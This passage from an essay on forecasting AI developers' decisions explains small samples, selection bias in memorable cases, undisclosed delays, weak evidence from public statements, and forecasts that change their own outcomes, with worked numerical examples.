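The AI industry provides very few cases. With the numbers in the worked example, a forecaster who always knew the direction would need roughly 200 settled questions before that advantage could be clearly distinguished from luck. There are fewer than 200 major AI developers, and fewer still have suffered a funding shock. Adding cases from shipbuilding or banking would enlarge the sample, but each would be less informative about AI.

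The cases that people remember are also unusual. Suppose 100 companies come under pressure and 10 of them gamble. If eight of the gambles end in a famous success or disaster, and only eight of the 90 cautious companies become well known, half of the well-known cases will be gambles. A forecaster who relied on them would use a base rate of 50% when the true rate was 10%. Structured analogies are particularly prone to this error, because experts can recall only cases they have heard of.

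Many of the decisions are secret. If developers postpone 20% of their major runs but only half of the delays become public, questions settled by public evidence will resolve "yes" 10% of the time. A forecaster who correctly believes that the true rate is 20% should still answer 10%. Anyone who later calculates a base rate from the settled questions will underestimate how often developers postpone runs.

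Developers' public statements are only weak evidence of what they will do, because developers also make them to influence rivals, investors and regulators. Suppose a developer that intends to postpone a training run would call for a slower pace 90% of the time, and one that doesn't intend to would do so 60% of the time. Hearing the call should multiply the odds that the developer intends to postpone by 1.5, which raises a 20% probability only to 27%. A cancelled contract for computing power would be better evidence, because a developer that planned to go ahead would rarely cancel one.

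Forecasts can also change what they predict. If a respected panel says there is a 70% chance that a developer will cut its tests, a regulator may ask to see them and the developer may keep them. The panel will then score poorly even though its warning worked. A forecast can instead help cause what it predicts. In a race where each company will hold back only if it expects its rival to do the same, a published forecast that one company will speed up could persuade its rival to speed up first, and the company might then follow.
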